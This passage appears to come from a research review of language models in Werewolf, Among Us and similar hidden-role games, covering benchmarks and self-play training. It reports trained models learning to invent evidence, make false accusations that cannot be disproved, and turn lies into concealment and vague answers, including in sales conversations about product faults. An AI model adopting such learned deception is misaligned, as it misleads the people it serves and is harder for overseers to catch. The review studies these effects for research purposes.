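Researchers have also ranked models by having them play full games of Werewolf. In an early example, *Werewolf Arena* (2024), Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen ran a tournament of Gemini and GPT models. Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Players bid for the chance to speak, so a model also had to decide when speaking would help it. The models are too old for us to infer much about current ones from the results, but later benchmarks built on the design.

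One of these is a benchmark by Foaster, which began with seven models and rates each separately as werewolf and villager. Each game has two werewolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch who can save one player and poison another. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks ties. One model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village, so weak teammates do not lower a strong villager's rating. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, every pair of models played ten games in each role.

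In Foaster's first tournament, GPT-5 was a better deceiver than the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 had the highest overall rating and was the strongest werewolf. GPT-5-mini was well behind it and, according to Foaster's analysis, could sway a vote but rarely kept up a deception into the second day.

The Grok models show the opposite pattern. Grok-4-fast-reasoning, a cheaper and faster relative of Grok-4, has a werewolf rating of 1,242, compared with 1,134 for Grok-4. The 108-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate of about 65%, but if each model played about 60 games as werewolves, it would be less than twice its standard error. Grok-4 made bold counter-claims, while the faster model usually kept quiet and encouraged other players' mistakes.

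A newer version does not necessarily deceive better either. Kimi-K2 has a werewolf rating of 1,168, and its later update, Kimi-K2-0905, has almost the same rating, 1,172, despite a large change in style. Foaster describes the original as a risk-taker that invents elaborate stories, and the update as more willing to sacrifice its partner to gain the village's trust.

Copies on the same team can give each other away. In one of Foaster's examples, two Grok-4 werewolves played against a village of Qwen3 models. Whenever one came under suspicion, the other quickly defended it, and a villager observed that they "don't defend independently". The village voted out one of them and the witch poisoned the other. Any two werewolves have a reason to protect each other, but copies may be more likely to use the same arguments when they do. Comparing them with pairs of werewolves from two different models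 would show whether villagers find copies easier to link.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, added Werewolf to their Game Arena in February 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second in an evaluation dated 22 January. Kelly says the models could spot inconsistencies between what a player claimed and how it voted, and use them to build agreement among teammates.

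The ranking gives each model a single rating, so it can't show whether Gemini led by lying well or by detecting lies well. Patel's Clocktower ranking has the same limitation, though it includes several models released after the first ranking.

### From ratings to games among copies

Leaderboards rank models by how well they do against other models. The 18 models in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study only occasionally played against copies of themselves. If the researchers chose the model for each seat independently, a given impostor and crewmate would be the same model in about one game in 18. In Foaster's contests between two different models, no werewolf lies to a villager of its own model.

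A model's rank therefore doesn't indicate how often its werewolves would fool its own villagers. Suppose model A has a rating of 1,200 in both roles, and model B has 1,400 in both. If the game is balanced, B should win about 76% of its games against A, whichever side it plays. But in all-same games, each model's werewolves face villagers with the same rating as their own, so the ratings predict the same result for A and B, although B is much better at both lying and detecting lies.

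Ratings by role allow a more useful prediction. If a third model is rated 1,400 as a werewolf and 1,200 as a villager, its werewolves should win about 76% of games where every player is a copy of it. As with the remainders for Hoodwinked and Mini-Mafia, a clearly different win rate in actual games would suggest that sharing weights matters.

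## What changes when copies are trained against each other

Leaderboards and tournaments test models whose weights stay fixed. In self-play training, copies of one model play both sides of a game, and training updates their shared weights based on the result, so both the liar and the listeners are slightly different in the next game.

### A round of self-play

*One Model, All Roles* trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf in this way. A round works as follows:

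1. Copies of the current model take every seat, each with the prompt for its own role. They all speak at once, and everyone reads the speeches before the next turn.
2. When the game ends, each player on the winning side receives a reward of 1 and each player on the losing side receives 0. Players who left the game early receive only 75% of their side's reward.
3. The training program estimates how much each speech, and then each word in it, contributed to the result.
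4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce what did better than expected, and less likely to produce what did worse.
5. The updated model fills every seat in the next game.

Suppose Boris, the werewolf, wins by claiming to be the seer. The training update makes future werewolves more likely to try that claim, and future villagers less likely to vote as the losing villagers did. Once the villagers learn to doubt such claims, the werewolves need a better lie, so lying and detection can improve together.

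One side wins every game, however badly both sides play, so training also rewards the winners' mistakes. The researchers saw models repeat the game's instructions and mix languages. To limit this, they first trained the model on games between human experts, had GPT-5 check every speech so that poor ones earned no credit, and stopped training when play deteriorated. Without these measures, training failed easily.

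The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The paper doesn't make clear which model played the villagers for the 72% figure. If it was the untrained model, the werewolves improved. If it was the trained model, the werewolves may have improved faster than the villagers, or the villagers may have got worse.

*One Model, All Roles* also reports that werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, while those who didn't survive hid it in 35%. Both groups come from the trained model, so the comparison can't show what training changed.

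### Habits that work only among copies

Players trained together can also settle on a private convention that fails against anyone else. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues found clear examples of this in a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor (*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

When all the crewmates were trained at once, they sometimes learned to say nothing at meetings and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. They also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness any murder or vote out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but they required no skill at judging lies. An impostor that knew the silence convention could stay silent too, and the crew would vote out an honest newcomer who spoke.

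Sarkar and colleagues solved this by freezing the weights of one crewmate so that it never learned the convention. The frozen crewmate still spoke, so voting out every speaker no longer worked.

### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

Whether a player wins is a poor guide to what it should have said, because a crewmate may vote correctly and still lose when the others vote wrongly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals to the usual reward for winning and completing tasks.

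The first loss trains crewmates to listen. Before the discussion and after each message, the program prompts every living crewmate to name the player it would vote for, and records the probability *p* that the crewmate gives to the real impostor. Training then reduces −log *p*. The loss is 1.39 when a crewmate gives the impostor a probability of 25%, and 0.22 when the probability is 80%.

The second signal rewards speaking. Let *B* be the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates. A speaker's reward is

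*B* after the message − *B* before it.

If three crewmates' suspicion of the impostor is 20%, 30% and 40% before a message, and 50%, 50% and 40% after it, the total, *B*, rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker earns a reward of 0.5. A message that moves suspicion away from the impostor earns a negative reward.

The starting model, RWKV with 1.5 billion parameters, won fewer than 20% of its games as the crew. Training on the ordinary reward improved this considerably, and adding the listening and speaking signals doubled the win rate again. Most of the second improvement came from the listening signal. With the ordinary reward alone, even a model that had already learned to identify impostors soon went back to voting at random. This is good evidence that detection accounted for much of the gain, although crews can also win by finishing their tasks.

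The impostor in these games had not learned to lie. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained impostors with the speaking reward reversed, retrained the crewmates against them, and repeated the process. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run. The impostors learned to speak like crewmates and to accuse whoever accused them, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

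So the crewmates had done more than exploit a naive liar. But these impostors came from the same starting model and training method, so the test does not show how the crew would do against an unrelated model. The two sides had also trained separately, so they were no longer exact copies.

The crewmates also learned to lie. They often invented evidence against the real impostor, because the speaking reward depends only on whether the others then suspect the right player.

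### Choosing between possible speeches

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a much smaller network to choose what it said. The language model first guessed every player's role and rated how reliable each player was. It then wrote several speeches, each with a different strategy, and the small network picked one. The network learned by playing against current and past versions of itself, and against language models with preset styles of play.

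The games had seven players, including two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. When the finished system played both sides, the village won 30% of games. With random voting, it would win about 8%, in a calculation that ignores the doctor. When the language model chose one side's speeches and actions without the trained choice, the win rate fell from 30% to 23% for the village and from 70% to 61% for the werewolves. The trained choice therefore helped both sides by similar amounts.

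Some of that help was unrelated to lying. The doctor learned to protect itself on the first night 94% of the time, compared with 62% for a language model without the network. The werewolves learned to choose their first victim almost at random, so the doctor could not predict their choice.

The system also did well with human players. In games with six people, it won 36% of the time as a villager and 67% as a werewolf. People in the same position won 38% and 66%, and a simpler agent without the trained network won 29% and 54%.

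Xu and colleagues trained another network by self-play alone, without the preset opponents. Against the original system, it won 26% of its games as the village and 66% as the werewolves, while the original won 30% and 70% against itself. They attribute the original's higher win rates to its more varied opponents, but the differences are close to the margin of error. The test also favours the original system because it had practised against earlier versions of itself.

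In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to vary the opponents. They found that imitation or self-play alone could make a Werewolf model rigid. It played well when two players claimed to be the seer, but much worse when only one or more than three did. They therefore trained it in games with a mixture of models, including GPT-4o and Claude.

### Turning speeches into a simpler game

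A network that only chooses between speeches can't use a strategy that the language model never suggests. In 2025, some of the same researchers changed the language model as well. The method of Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, repeats three stages:

1. Copies of Llama 3 8B play Werewolf and write several possible speeches at each turn. A program groups speeches with similar meanings, such as claiming to be the seer or defending a teammate.
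2. The program replaces each speech with its group, which gives a simpler game with a limited number of moves. It plays this game against itself many times and keeps a regret score for each move, which is how much better that move would have done than the current strategy.
3. It uses these scores to train Llama to prefer some of its original speeches to others. The retrained Llama then writes new speeches, and the process starts again.

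The paper describes the third stage as favouring speeches with lower regret, but a higher regret score means a better move in its formula. Either the description is a mistake or the program uses the opposite sign.

To measure progress, Xu and colleagues had the model from each round play 100 games against the model from the third and last round.

| Training round | Wins as werewolves | Wins as village | Werewolves identified by village |
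|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 72% |

The opponent is the same in every row, so the table shows each side's progress separately. Both sides improved, and the village became better at identifying werewolves. The werewolves gained more, but each figure comes from 100 games, so the difference between the two sides' gains could easily be due to chance. The table has no row for Llama before training. The fixed opponent is the final version of the same model, so the gains could partly be specific to that opponent.

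The final model played against its own copies and four rival systems, including one from 2023, and its copies were the hardest opponents on both sides. Its werewolves won about 75% to 84% of games against the rivals' villages, compared with 73% against its own. Its village won about 31% to 42% of games against the rivals' werewolves, compared with 27% against its own.

### Learning against a stronger model

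*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* compares self-play with training against a different model. The main experiment used the games Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, the hidden players have a different secret word from everyone else, and in Insider, they know a word that the others have to guess.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning turns by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, a larger open model from Google. They then used reinforcement learning with wins and losses as the main reward. The model being trained held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model were its teammates, and Gemma played the other side. They ran eight games from each starting position so that the program could compare the results. For example, if the model wins six of the eight games, the speeches from each win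 get a weight of +0.58 and those from each loss get −1.73.

In the tests, the trained model played every role on one side against Gemma, in the three training games and three others (Spyfall, The Resistance and Chameleon). The table shows its win rates.

| Model | Games | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained | 29% | 49% | 81% |
| | New | 20% | 33% | 37% |
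| Qwen3-4B | Trained | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| | New | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained | 42% | 61% | 82% |
| | New | 46% | 48% | 56% |

The gains in the trained games are reliable, since every repeat of the 4B experiment produced them. The 54% win rate in new games is less typical. The researchers used those same games to help choose the stopping point, and a second run stopped at the same point won only 38%. Ten other runs, which used half as many games per update but lasted 240 updates instead of 180, averaged 46%. The usual gain over imitation may therefore be closer to six percentage points than 15.

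Longer training made the problem worse. In the main run, another 60 updates raised the win rate to 86% in the games used for training but lowered it to 45% in new games. Spies in The Resistance went from sabotaging 98% of their missions to sabotaging 60%.

In the self-play version, one copy of the model played every seat on both sides. After 40 updates, it won 69% of the trained games against Gemma, about the same as the main version at that stage, although it had not faced Gemma during reinforcement learning. What it learned from its own copies therefore helped against another model. Near the 90th update, however, its speeches began running to the length limit, and restarting the training didn't help. None of the 12 runs with a single trained seat collapsed this way.

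### Detection transfers better than deception

The same researchers tested the main Qwen3-4B run against Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in training. The next table combines all six games. The majority side has to find the hidden players, who have to avoid discovery.

| Side played by Qwen3-4B | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
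| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved the majority side by about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B. It improved the hidden side by more than 22 points against Gemma but not at all against Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because the model had learned which deceptions work on Gemma. If the same happens in self-play, a werewolf could become very good at fooling its own copies without becoming a better liar in general. The self-play version collapsed too early to test this, and its published results combine both sides.

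Better rule-following explains part of the gain from imitation. In Chameleon, players who know a secret word have to hint at it without revealing it. The model named the word in 90% of its speeches before training and in 28% after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the share of invalid actions in new games from 0.6% to 5.9%, so its gains must have come from something other than better rule-following.

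Much of the majority's gain in Werewolf came from sharing information and voting together. Seers reported their findings in 63% of speeches and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, both up from 35% after imitation. In 37 of 60 games, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. Villagers who repeat the first seer's speech may not be judging whether it is true. A werewolf trained against them could learn to claim to be the seer first, as Sarkar and colleagues' impostors learned to imitate crewmates.

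The new games are better evidence of detection because they have no seer. In these games, the share of majority votes that fell on a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. Some voters may have copied a teammate, but somebody had to identify the right player without being told.

The hidden players also changed how they lied. They accused players they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22%, and said other things they knew to be false in 8%, down from 13%. The other players usually can't disprove a false accusation from the record of the game.

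A similar change appeared outside the games. The researchers gave the model 290 conversations in which it had a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it was selling. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations after imitation training to 40% after reinforcement learning, while concealment and vague answers rose from 27% to 39%. The share of truthful answers didn't change reliably. Training on hidden-role games may therefore make a model's deception harder to catch without making the model more honest.

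### Measuring both skills before and after training

A side's win rate depends on night kills, disclosure and luck as well as on lying and detection. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used narrower tests in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. When they rewarded a single player only for winning, with fixed models in the other seats, progress was erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, only the Assassin improved steadily. It learned to say very little and concentrate on guessing who Merlin was.

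Zhang and colleagues then rewarded detection and deception directly. For detection, a model read part of a game and guessed the hidden roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. For deception, a model played an ally of the werewolf who tries to turn the vote against an innocent player. In four runs, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose by 7 to 26 percentage points. Four other models gained 2 to 29 points.

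These results show that training can improve either skill. They can't show which skill improves faster when one model learns both, because the detection and deception scores use different scales and come from separate training runs. This matters for the claim that reinforcement learning favours deception, discussed in "How deception and detection change with model size".

Ye and colleagues tested one model in both roles, before and after its last stage of training, in 50 games on each side against GPT-4o. As a villager, the model voted more accurately after training. As a werewolf, it was judged by GPT-4o's mistakes, such as failing to vote or poisoning an innocent player. This is a sound way to measure deception, because GPT-4o is the listener both before and after training. But the training used many different models, so the results don't show what copies learn from each other.

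None of these experiments fully separates skill at deception from skill at lie detection in a model trained by self-play. Games between the old and new versions of the model could separate them: playing the new version as werewolves against the old version as villagers would measure the gain in deception, and swapping the roles would measure the gain in detection. Repeating both tests with an unrelated model as the opponent would show how much of each gain depends on playing against versions of the same model.
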